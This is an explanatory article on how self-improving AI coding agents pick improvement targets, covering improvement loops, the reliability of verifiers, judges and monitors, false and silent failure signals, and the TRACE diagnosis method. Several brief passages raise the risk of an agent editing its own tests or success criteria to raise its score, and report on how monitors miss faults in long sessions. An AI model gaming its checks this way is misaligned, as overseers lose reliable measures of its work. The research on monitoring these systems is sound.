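# How self-improving AI systems choose what to improve, and who makes that choice

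## The parts of a self-improvement loop

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system changes itself or builds its successor, and the resulting system carries out the next round of changes. The classic version of the idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". The systems called RSI today are more modest. Many are coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read a software project, run commands and edit files. A coding agent is itself a software project, so it can work on its own code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers on self-improvement posted since 2024. Of these, 74% dated from 2026, though the searches favoured recent work.

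Such an agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is a trained neural network that stores what it has learned in numerical weights. The harness, which some researchers call the scaffold, is everything around the model that lets it act: prompts, tools, memory and control code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent at time t as Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the harness. Changing θ requires a training run, which is slow and costly and can alter behaviour on all kinds of tasks. Σ can be changed by editing text or code, which is quicker and easier to undo.

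The harness can make a large difference. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the harness around four fixed models across 176 settings. Ready-made tools for reading and searching files helped the models that were weak at the command line. Models that were good at it worked well with the command line alone, and cost much less to run that way. So changing the harness may fix a failure that looks like a gap in the model, but a change that helps one model may add cost without helping another.

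### What counts as self-improvement

Ren and colleagues use the term "self-improvement" only for lasting changes to θ or Σ. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again doesn't qualify, because what it learns is held in temporary state, such as the conversation so far, and is normally lost when the task ends. The practical test is whether the agent is still different when it starts the next, unrelated task.

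Ordinary training does produce a different model, but engineers pick the data, run the optimiser and decide when to stop. Ren and colleagues count training as self-improvement when the training signal comes from the agent's own runs. This broad definition includes a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, even when the model does not choose what it practises.

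People who use AI to write code are a different case. Anthropic has reported that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. But Chen and colleagues note that choosing the research direction remained a bottleneck that kept people in the loop.

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, grades systems by who proposes, applies and validates changes. At level 1, people do all three. At level 2, the system proposes changes, and people validate and apply them. At level 3, the system does all three, but by a procedure it cannot change. At level 4, it can also rewrite that procedure, and at level 5, the gains also carry over to other domains. The survey writes one step of improvement as xₜ₊₁ = Impₜ(xₜ), where xₜ is the state of the whole system and Impₜ is the mechanism that improves it. It calls the process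 recursive only if Impₜ is a part of xₜ that the system may modify, so that a step can change the mechanism too.

### Where the system ends

All these definitions rely on the word "self". *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) defines self-modification as a change that a system's own functioning produces, and adds that anyone who uses the term must first specify the system's boundary.

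Whether "the AI is improving itself" is true depends on what "the AI" includes. If it includes only the model, a training run is something that engineers do to it. If it also includes the model's harness, an agent that rewrites its own search tool has modified itself, even though its weights haven't changed. If it includes the whole laboratory, with its researchers, training code and computers, nearly every new model is self-improvement, as it would have been before any AI wrote code. Koch warns that widening the definition changes which system is under discussion and gives the smaller system inside it no new power.

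The same shift can happen with claims about decisions. If the system is defined to include the researchers who pick the next project, then "the system chose its own target" is true even when those researchers made the choice.

### Six jobs and a missing file

A self-improving AI system changes through a repeated cycle called an improvement loop, which involves six jobs: act, judge, diagnose, choose a target, make the change, and accept or reject it. A coding agent that receives bug reports about a large software project and keeps editing the wrong file can illustrate all six.

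Coding agents often fail to find the code they need to change. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that 35% to 40% of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of test tasks made from real bug reports, never located the right file. *LoLBench* (2026), which sets longer tasks on large software systems, traced the failures of 28 agents to phases of the work. Finding the right place in the code accounted for the largest share, at 30.9 units on average, followed by editing at 25.3.

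The first part of the loop is acting. The agent reads a bug report, searches the project, chooses a file, edits it and submits the result. An episode is one complete attempt, including everything the agent did.

The loop then needs a verdict. In this case it comes from a verifier, a mechanical, rule-based check. The verifier runs the project's test suite, and the tests still fail. The verdict could instead come from a judge, a person or model that assesses the finished episode, or from a monitor, which watches the agent while it works. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent with a built-in monitor. This monitor is a separate language-model process that checks the run every 30 seconds by default and can send the agent a note or, in serious cases, cancel it. Verdicts from any of these sources can be wrong, and even a correct one contains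 little information. Here, the failed tests don't show that the file was the problem.

Diagnosis identifies the cause of a failure, and the same symptom can have different causes. *SHERLOC* (2026) describes a system for locating the code behind a bug. Its developers sorted by hand the 55 cases in which the system's top answer missed entirely. In 22, the system had explored the right area, often opening the right file, but then named a different location. In 15 it reached the right directory but picked the wrong file, and in 14 it was in the wrong module. A test suite would not distinguish these failures, but they need different fixes. An agent that sees the right file but doesn't choose it needs a better way of making its final choice, while an agent in the wrong module needs a better search. The *LoLBench* team used fixed rules and a language-model judge for the equivalent work, rather than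 sorting by hand.

The same batch of episodes will also show other faults, such as clumsy edits, slow runs and high bills. The planner is whatever chooses which fault the next round will address. In SICA, the planner is a model, the best agent so far, which looks through an archive of earlier versions and their benchmark results with instructions to identify an improvement and implement it. One of those benchmarks tests whether the agent can find where a named piece of code is defined. At the ninth iteration, the agent built a locator for this task that uses the code's syntax tree.

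The improver is whoever designs and makes the change. In SICA, one agent is both the planner and the improver, and it edits its own codebase. In ADAS, an earlier system with a similar loop, a separate agent that never changes does the editing. A human programmer could also have written the locator, or a laboratory could have trained the model on more file-finding tasks without changing the harness.

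The remaining job belongs to the acceptance gate. SICA keeps every version in its archive, and a formula decides which of them carries out the next round:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300))

Score is benchmark performance between 0 and 1, cost is in dollars per problem and time is in seconds. A run that hits the time limit loses half its value. After the agent added the locator, the code-finding score rose from 0.33 to 0.40, and the score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.27 to 0.47. The tool probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because the code-finding score was 0.35 before the agent changed anything and the SWE-bench score was back at 0.27 four iterations later. Robeyns and colleagues also blame poor data for the low code-finding scores.

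The formula also influences what the agent chooses to improve. A correct answer that uses up the money and nearly runs out of time scores 0.5, the same as a wrong answer that is instant and free. Robeyns and colleagues report that much of SICA's early improvement came from faster file editing and lower cost. The agent picked these targets, but researchers had written the formula that rewarded some targets more than others, so a system can choose what to improve while people still shape that choice.

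Some loops don't have every part. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a loop that attempts no benchmark tasks during improvement. A language model reads the agent's source code, looks for limitations and writes several proposals, each naming a capability to improve and a mechanism for improving it. ELITE implements each proposal on a separate copy of the parent agent, compares the results, and rebuilds the compatible mechanisms into one descendant. The gate checks only that the descendant compiles, has the required interfaces and gets through a basic run. If the descendant fails, ELITE keeps the parent.

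In the file-finding example, ELITE would have to spot the weak search tool by reading the code, without seeing which bug reports the agent had failed to fix. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 86.7% and 88.3% for two loops that use task results to guide their changes. ELITE trailed them by fewer than two tasks in each case. Its performance fell sharply when the validity checks were removed.

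### Two ancestors

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The initial program contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher goes through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher too. Utility is typically the expected sum of future rewards, and the designer writes it into the machine's axioms.

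Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is better than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes the option to keep searching and find something better later, so the proof also shows that waiting would not be better. Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal for this reason. However, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time. For example, nobody has a proof that a new search tool will help with next month's bug reports. Current systems run tests instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent named after Schmidhuber's design, uses benchmark performance to guide its search.

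The loop's other precursor came from business computing. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) addressed a concern at IBM, their employer, that software was becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair. They proposed pairing each component, such as a database or a printer, with an "autonomic manager" that monitors the component, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it. All four stages use a shared store of knowledge. Planning from the monitor's reports is a separate, named stage in this cycle, and human administrators set the goals.

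In one example, an accounting system installs five new modules. Within minutes, regression tests, which check that old functions still work, detect faulty output in three of them, and the system returns to its previous version before diagnosing the problem. A "problem determiner" then analyzes the logs and the dependencies between modules, infers which module caused the fault and sends a ticket to a human developer, whose only role is to repair it.

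| Job | SICA | ELITE | IBM's accounting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | The coding agent | No task runs inside the loop | The new modules |
| Judge | Benchmark scoring | No task verdicts inside the loop | Regression tests |
| Diagnose | The best agent so far | A language model reading the source code | The problem determiner |
| Choose a target | The same agent | The same model, with several targets at once | The problem determiner |
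| Make the change | The same agent | The same model | A human developer |
| Accept or reject | A utility formula | Checks that the program is sound | Regression tests and automatic reversal |

Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over decisions gradually. Automated functions would at first only gather information for administrators, later suggest actions, and eventually make the lower-level decisions themselves. People would make fewer decisions, and mostly higher-level ones.

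### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues call improvement bounded when a system improves against a fixed outside criterion. They call it open-ended when the system may also change the criterion or the way it improves, with no fixed outside standard. Nearly all the papers in their collection study bounded improvement.

Koch distinguishes between changing the improvement process and changing the criterion used to judge improvements. SICA's process changes because the agent that does the editing is also the agent being edited, but the formula that ranks the versions stays fixed. Koch similarly describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as rewriting its own improvement code under selection criteria that come from outside the system. He finds no uncontroversial case of an artificial system that revises its own evaluation criterion. Even a system that did so would have to keep some standard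 fixed while judging the revision.

Researchers disagree about how recursive existing AI systems are. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, class virtually all current agents as "weak" recursive self-improvement, which raises task performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. They write that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form, in which the capacity to improve also grows. An agent that rewrites the code it uses for rewriting would seem to rank higher on the scale in *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*. SICA's results cannot settle this disagreement, because its benchmarks measure how well each version codes, not how good its ideas for the next version are. Robeyns and colleagues identify those ideas as a weak point, because poor early suggestions often lowered the quality of later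 ones.

A fixed criterion does not determine what to improve. A better file search, a faster editor and a cheaper prompt might all raise the same score, and a formula that ranks only finished versions can't be used to decide which to try first. Chen and colleagues treat the choice of what deserves evaluation as a problem that comes before verification and that their ranking of verification methods does not cover. However good a loop's tests are, they don't settle how it gets from reports of trouble to a target for improvement, or who chooses that target.

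## Problem signals from monitors and judges

A problem signal is any report that something went wrong, provided the loop uses it to decide what to change. An error message that is logged but never read does not count, even if it is accurate. A complete signal identifies the episode, the step where the fault occurred, the kind of fault and the evidence for it, but most signals contain much less.

A verifier takes little compute to run and usually gives the same result each time, but it works only where someone can state success as a rule. A judge can assess qualities that are hard to state as rules, such as whether a reply answered the customer's question, and it usually adds a written explanation. A monitor may flag a problem early enough to prevent damage, but it has to decide before the outcome of the episode is known.

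User complaints and business metrics are two further sources of problem signals for deployed products. Complaints cover only the faults that users notice and bother to report. A customer who receives too large a refund, for example, probably won't report it. Business metrics, such as the share of customers who complete an order, cover all customers. But a fall in completed orders doesn't show which episodes went wrong or what the fault was, and the cause may be unrelated to the agent, such as a price rise.

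### Signals in place of human judgment

Chen and colleagues argue that every improvement loop assumes some signal can replace human judgment, and that how well the signal does so limits what the loop can achieve. They rank signals by reliability. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, come first because they are sound by construction. Execution feedback from tests, compilers and benchmarks comes second. It is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Learned judges come third because a judge's competence limits what it can assess. Intrinsic signals, such as a model's confidence in an answer or the agreement among several of its answers, come last. They require the fewest resources and apply to the most tasks, but they are also the easiest to game.

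Loops that use signals from nearer the top have improved more, though Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. They cite an experiment in which models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of change fell by 55% over the rounds, and the models mostly reworded their existing work. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

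*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted 55 improvement loops across 22 domains. All but two were in domains where a test, a simulation or the reproduction of a published result can check practical work. The exceptions were one loop in robotic manipulation and a narrow one in law. Eight domains had no loop. The count suggests that people rarely manage to build a loop without an easy check. It doesn't prove that a better signal makes a loop more effective, because researchers tend to start where checking is easy.

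### Four meanings of "external"

Ren and colleagues sort signals by whether they come from inside or outside the system. One of their historical examples is EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. The user's judgments were external in every sense, but people also call test suites and second models external. "External" can refer to four properties, and a signal may have some of them without the others.

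Problem signals differ in four properties. The first is who wrote the test, rubric or prompt. The second is whether the system can alter the signal. Even if human programmers wrote a project's tests, an agent that can edit the test folder can delete the ones that fail. The third is whether the signal's errors are correlated with the system's own. A judge that no agent can tamper with is still little use if it makes mistakes in the same cases as the agent. The fourth is who may update the signal when it proves mistaken or out of date. Somebody needs that right, because otherwise the errors are never corrected.

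A judge that is a second copy of the agent's own model is a hard case because the answer depends on which property is in question.

| Signal | Who wrote it? | Can the agent alter it? | Does it share the agent's errors? | Who may update it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen second copy on a separate server | The laboratory and whoever wrote the judge's prompt | No | Yes | The staff who run it |
| Second copy that always uses the latest weights | The same people | Indirectly, through changes to the model | Yes | In effect, the loop |
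| Judge from another company | That company and whoever wrote the prompt | No | Often | That company and the staff who run it |
| Human-written tests in an editable folder | Programmers | Yes | Probably less | Programmers and the agent |

Tan and colleagues use the same model to write and check training questions in MetaRSI-v1, a system that can change its training data, harness and weights. One copy of the model writes a question and an answer. Another copy solves the question without seeing that answer, and the system keeps the item only if the answers match and it passes further checks. Hiding the first answer prevents copying, but if the model has learned a false fact, both copies are likely to give the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure establishes consistency but does not correct shared errors. Chen and colleagues describe a worse version of the problem,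 in which a loop rewards confident answers and so reinforces the mistakes the model is most sure of.

Replacing the second copy with another company's model may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture, and that more accurate models also made more similar errors. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

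Adding more judges doesn't remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the best single model did at least as well as the panel. If the errors of each pair of judges have correlation ρ, n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine are equivalent to two when ρ is about 0.44. The figure may not apply to judging an agent's episodes, which is a different task, but agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

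MetaRSI-v1 cannot change its final evaluator, the tasks that evaluator uses or the rule for releasing a new version. Tan and colleagues reason that a system that can change its own definition of success could raise its score without becoming more capable. They would allow a verifier to change between final evaluations, but only to cover more cases.

### The only channel, and an expiry date

Tan and colleagues also define the signal formally. For each attempt k at a task, the evidence set E = {(tₖ, τₖ, yₖ)} contains the task tₖ, a record τₖ of the agent's actions and the outcome yₖ. A fixed program, Σ, compiles this evidence into the learning signal, σ = Σ(E). For each failed attempt, σ records how the attempt ended, what the agent did to cause that and what general weakness might lie behind it. The episode record and the verifier's report must support the first two entries, while the third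 is the model's hypothesis.

In this design, the planner, which proposes changes, receives information about the tasks only through σ. If the evidence set contains no long conversations, or the compiler drops a detail, the planner doesn't get that information. ELITE, the loop that improves an agent by reading its source code, has no such channel.

A change to the agent's behaviour also invalidates every earlier signal, because those signals came from attempts by the system before the change. When SICA gained its code locator, for example, its earlier failures to find code had come from an agent without one, and only new runs could show which of them would happen again. MetaRSI-v1 therefore runs the changed system and compiles the signal again. This rule excludes one of the six possible orders for two different kinds of change.

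Changing a system probably doesn't invalidate all the earlier evidence about its problems. A new search tool is unlikely to fix clumsy editing, for example, so old reports of clumsy edits still carry some weight. MetaRSI-v1's formula for the next signal, σ′ = Σ(E ∪ E′), combines the evidence behind the last change, E, with new evidence from the changed system, E′.

A judge's measured error rates can expire too. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge code patches from 35 public versions of one coding agent on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. The usual way to correct for a judge's mistakes is

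p = (q − a) / (c − a)

where p is the true success rate, q is the share of patches that the judge accepts, a is the share of bad patches that it accepts and c is the share of good ones. Developers can measure a and c on an old version of the agent and reuse them for the new one. When Li did this, the average error in the gap between the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction made matters worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. The rates had changed between versions, and the division by c − a, typically between 0.19 and 0.38, magnified the error.

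The judges also accepted failed patches at higher rates when they came from stronger agents, even after Li allowed for differences in the tasks. The gap between the stronger and weaker half of the agents was 21 to 26 points, and the pattern held for a second coding agent, OpenHands. This is a correlation across published systems, so it doesn't prove that improving an agent makes its judge worse. But if a loop keeps the same judge, there is reason to measure the judge again after each large gain.

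### When most flags are false

Even a judge with low error rates can produce mostly false flags if real failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in 500 (5%) of 10,000 episodes. The judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 good episodes. It raises 450 true flags and 475 false ones, so about 49% of its flags are correct, and it misses 50 failures.

In general, if π is the share of episodes that fail, c the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of good episodes that it wrongly flags, then

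share of flags that are real = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

With the same judge, 82% of flags are correct when 20% of the agent's episodes fail, but only 15% are correct when 1% fail. So the flags become less reliable as the agent improves, even if the judge's accuracy stays the same. For 90% of flags to be correct at a 5% failure rate, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of good episodes.

False flags can hide the largest real problem when they cluster on one behavior. If they were scattered, they would waste effort, but the largest real problem might still stand out. Suppose that the 450 true flags divide evenly among nine faults, 50 for each, while 300 of the false flags come from refund messages that the judge marks down for being short, though they are polite. A planner that ranks problems by number of flags will choose refund messages, which have six times as many flags as any real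 fault. Running more episodes will only add more of these false flags. If the improver then lengthens the messages, the flags will disappear and the loop will record a success, even though the agent is no more capable than before.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, produced clusters like this under controlled conditions. He built a simulated customer-support desk where a script handled every request correctly, then made faulty copies of the episodes by changing one thing in each. One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 33 of the 100 correct episodes, and every false flag fell in three of the six kinds of case:

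- 13 of 17 full-price refunds
- 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee
- 10 of 16 orders that had already received a refund

The judge flagged none of the other 50 correct episodes. A planner counting the judge's flags would have tried to fix refund handling, where the script had made no mistakes.

The same judge appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It could not have detected any of them, because it read the same text as in the correct episodes, so it flagged the faulty copies exactly as often as the originals. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting a judge's flag rate on matching correct episodes from its flag rate on faulty ones. He also found that updating the software that runs the judge, with the same model and prompt, reduced its false flags from 33 to 23, so a routine update may make an agent appear to have improved.

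A cluster of flags can also reflect a disagreement about standards. On customer-service tasks, one of Li's judges reversed a nine-point difference between two agents by penalising a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored. Those flags were false only if the habit doesn't matter, and someone has to decide that before counting them.

### How accurate judges are on agent episodes

The table puts measured error rates into the formula above. The last column assumes that 5% of episodes fail, as in the worked example.

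| Judge | Failures caught | Good work wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash on code patches (Li) | 34% | 10% | 16% |
| GPT-5 mini on code patches (Li) | 34% | 13% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Sol on code patches (Li) | 60% | 22% | 12% |
| 14-billion-parameter model, reply only (Mohammadi) | 61% | 33% | 9% |
| The same model, told to check every step (Mohammadi) | 86% | 0 of 100 | 55% to 100% |
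| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step (Mohammadi) | 99% | 100% | 5% |

Li's rates are medians across the 35 agents, which failed on 22% to 80% of the issues. With so many failures, most flags would point to real problems. At a failure rate of 50%, about 73% of GPT-6 Sol's flags would do so. The low figures apply to an agent that usually succeeds, as a deployed product presumably would. Some of the judges' apparent errors may also be errors in the tests. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine 175 patches that failed the tests but satisfied most of the judges, and it disputed the test result in 41 cases. Allowing for such disputes lowered the average share of bad patches each judge accepted by only two to four percentage points.

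Li's judges saw only the finished patch, not how the agent produced it. Mohammadi's results suggest that seeing the steps can help a lot. When the 14-billion-parameter model checked each step, it caught every fault that the reply concealed, but it was bad at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge caught one of the four every time, but the other three only once in 42 attempts.

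Mohammadi also used this model to run the support desk, so the agent and the judge were the same model. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 episodes, and the step-checking judge flagged six of those 13. In the seven it missed, the agent had stopped early and written a reply that sounded like a solution. The judge could have missed them because it shared the agent's blind spots or because of the instructions it was given. When the same model read only the reply, it flagged 11 of the 13 faulty episodes, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 that the checker had passed.

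These support episodes are short, and accuracy on short episodes may not predict accuracy on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods, each with five models, on 931 episodes of agents using phone apps. No method was consistently the most accurate, and accuracy depended on the model as well as the method. A team therefore can't safely assume that a judge's accuracy on a published benchmark will hold for its own agent.

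Planners also use a judge's explanations, which are less reliable than its flags. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators check judges' criticisms of customer-service and data-science agents. The judges assessed each step without seeing what came later, as a live monitor would. For the strongest judge, the annotators agreed with the location of the error about 88% of the time and with the reasoning about 65% of the time. The judge therefore often flagged the right step for the wrong reason, which could lead an improver to fix the wrong thing. The annotators reviewed only what the judges had flagged, so these figures don't show how many errors the judges missed.

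Such measurements are scarce partly because reliable labels are hard to obtain. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes per episode. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) identifies the lack of fully verifiable labels as a central obstacle to evaluating monitors for misbehaviour. Human experts also sometimes disagree. In a set of web-agent episodes that Li reanalysed, two experts gave the same verdict on 89% of those both had labelled.

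### Silent problems

In the worked example, the judge missed 50 failures. Anyone who knows that the judge catches 90% of failures can estimate that number and look for the missed ones. A silent problem, meaning one that nobody built a detector for, is harder to deal with. It produces no flags, so a planner that works only from signals will never select it.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found silent problems in their company's product, an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of tests, a gate passed all 100 conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the scores from a separate model judge.

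In a later set of 220 conversations, that judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of the notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. Brand voice also accounted for 43 of the 74 entries in the judge's problem log. A planner using this log would have worked on the agent's tone instead of its failure to keep track of orders.

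The test conversations deliberately included many difficult cases, so ordinary customers may have seen fewer defects. But no statistical correction could have recovered the true defect rate from the gate's results, because the correction formula scales the number of flags to allow for the judge's errors, and there were no flags to scale. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that never fails anything gives no information about how many problems exist.

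Monitoring metrics can improve while performance falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how well models track changing information over 100 turns. When the models kept the full conversation history, including their own replies, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns. None of the study's quality measures or detectors gave a reliable early warning across models. The replies remained about as coherent as before, and a measure of their stability rose as accuracy fell.

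Chen and colleagues describe a problem they call frame lock-in, in which a loop can have accurate signals and make steady progress toward an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. The loop's own measurements don't reveal this because none of them test the objective itself, so someone outside the loop has to check it.

Human review can find silent problems, as it did for Zhang and colleagues, but reviewers also miss some. When two people independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed about 8 conversations, and in 7 of those one reviewer had overlooked a real defect.

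## From failed episodes to missing capabilities

A judge's verdict, even when correct, covers only one episode, such as a customer not getting her refund. A planner needs a claim about the system, for example that it often opens the wrong customer record, because an improvement should also help with future requests.

One failure can have several causes. If an agent opens the wrong record and also ignores the refund policy, either mistake could have spoiled the request. The effects of a mistake may also appear only many steps later. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it went wrong, but an agent can carry on, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out.

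*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two top-ten lists. One agent fetched the right table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and used the film below it instead. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. The mistake was in reading the table, though someone who saw only the answer might think the agents count badly.

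An agent can also fail or succeed by luck. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the whole attempt, it will fail a ten-step task about 40% of the time, even though it can do every step. An agent that opens the wrong order may still refund the right amount because both orders cost the same.

### How TRACE identifies a missing capability

Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system built at Stanford that turns a batch of episodes into a list of missing capabilities and then trains the agent on each one. They define a capability as one or more actions that are necessary for success on some subset of tasks. Let X be the tasks that need capability c. Let y = 1 if an episode succeeds and ν = 1 if the agent exercised c in it. Then, for every task in X,

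y = 1 ⇒ ν = 1

Retrieving the right customer record meets this definition, because an agent can't cancel a flight or change a seat without it. So does finding the right file in a software project.

The analysis has two phases. In the discovery phase, a language model reads the tool calls, tool results and final replies from many episodes and writes a dictionary of candidate capabilities, each with a fixed name and description. In the labelling phase, the model rereads the episodes and labels each one for every capability in the dictionary. The label is NA if the task did not need the capability, PRESENT if the task needed it and the agent used it, and LACKING if the task needed it and the agent did not use it. Fixing the dictionary first prevents different runs from recording the same failure under different names, such as "wrong record" and "poor search".

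TRACE then calculates two numbers for each capability. An episode is applicable if its label is anything other than NA.

gap = (LACKING failures / applicable failures) − (LACKING successes / applicable successes)

coverage = LACKING failures / all failures

The method repeats the labelling several times and keeps only the capabilities that consistently have a gap of at least 0.20 and coverage of at least 0.10.

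Suppose a customer-service agent has 60 successes and 40 failures.

| Candidate | Lacking in applicable failures | Lacking in applicable successes | Gap | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves the right record | 18 of 30 | 5 of 50 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 18/40 = 0.45 | Kept |
| Polite tone | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 20/40 = 0.50 | Dropped |
| Spots duplicate accounts | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 − 0 = 1.00 | 3/40 = 0.075 | Dropped |

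A planner that looked only at failures would work on politeness, because more failures lack politeness than lack record retrieval. But the successes show that the agent does just as well when it is curt. The largest gap is in handling duplicate accounts, but that problem is behind only three failures, so the coverage threshold excludes it. The threshold is a sensible default if all failures are equally serious, but a bad one if a duplicate account means paying somebody twice.

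In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) ran into the problem of counting failures alone when they studied which route delivers the malicious instructions that lead agents to unsafe actions. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but this count mostly reflected what was in the benchmark, because those responses also carried the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks.

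The capabilities that TRACE finds missing may be present but unreliable. In the example, the agent retrieved the right record in 57 of the 80 episodes that needed it, so it can do the job, but not consistently. A LACKING label describes the agent's behavior in one episode, and a reminder in the prompt might be enough to change that behavior. The same doubt applies to the models that diagnose failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether they do badly because they lack the ability or because they fail to express information they already encode.

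### One training environment for each deficit

On τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, TRACE selected four capabilities for training:

- **Structured data reasoning.** A customer wanted an economy flight after 11 a.m. The agent misread which price in the search results belonged to economy, and the booking failed.
- **Tool-calling precision.** A customer wanted a refund to the credit card used for the order. The agent chose the right tool but gave it the number of a gift card.
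- **Multi-step task completion.** A customer wanted two reservations cancelled and a third changed. The agent cancelled one and said goodbye.
- **Precondition verification.** The agent cancelled a basic economy ticket without checking whether the policy allowed it, which it didn't.

For each capability, another model writes a synthetic training environment, a program that generates practice tasks from random seeds and scores the attempts. The environment keeps the tools and rules of the real setting, but success depends mainly on that one capability. For structured data reasoning, the environment generates flight or shop databases in which the agent must find and compare records. On tasks that require changing the database, the agent scores 1.0 if it leaves the database in the right state and tells the customer the right thing, 0.3 if only the database is right, and 0 otherwise.

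TRACE trains with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the agent attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's reward r becomes a score relative to the group,

(r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. If all attempts earn the same reward there is nothing to learn, and TRACE discards the group. Its instructions for writing environments therefore ask for tasks that the untrained agent solves about 30% to 60% of the time. This suits a capability that the agent has some of the time. An agent that never manages the task would get little from it.

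TRACE freezes the model and trains an adapter, a set of extra weights, for each capability. In the main experiment, each adapter is about 5% of the size of the 30-billion-parameter model. TRACE then freezes the adapters and trains a small gate that picks one of them for each token (roughly, a word or part of a word) as the agent works.

### What TRACE achieved

Kang and colleagues tested the agent on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench. The table gives the percentage it passed with each of two underlying models.

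| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent | 32.9 | 50.0 |
| GRPO on the benchmark's own environment | 37.8 | 53.7 |
| AWM, training in general-purpose synthetic environments | 38.4 | – |
| GEPA, an automatic search for better prompts | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| One TRACE adapter, one capability | 40.3 | 55.4 |
| One adapter trained on all four capabilities | 40.9 | – |
| TRACE, separate adapters and a gate | 48.2 | 59.1 |

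In three repeats of the main comparison with random sampling, TRACE averaged 46.1%, GEPA 38.0% and GRPO 36.4%, and TRACE's 95% confidence interval did not overlap with the others. The improvement on this benchmark therefore looks real, but it is less clear how much of it came from the diagnosis.

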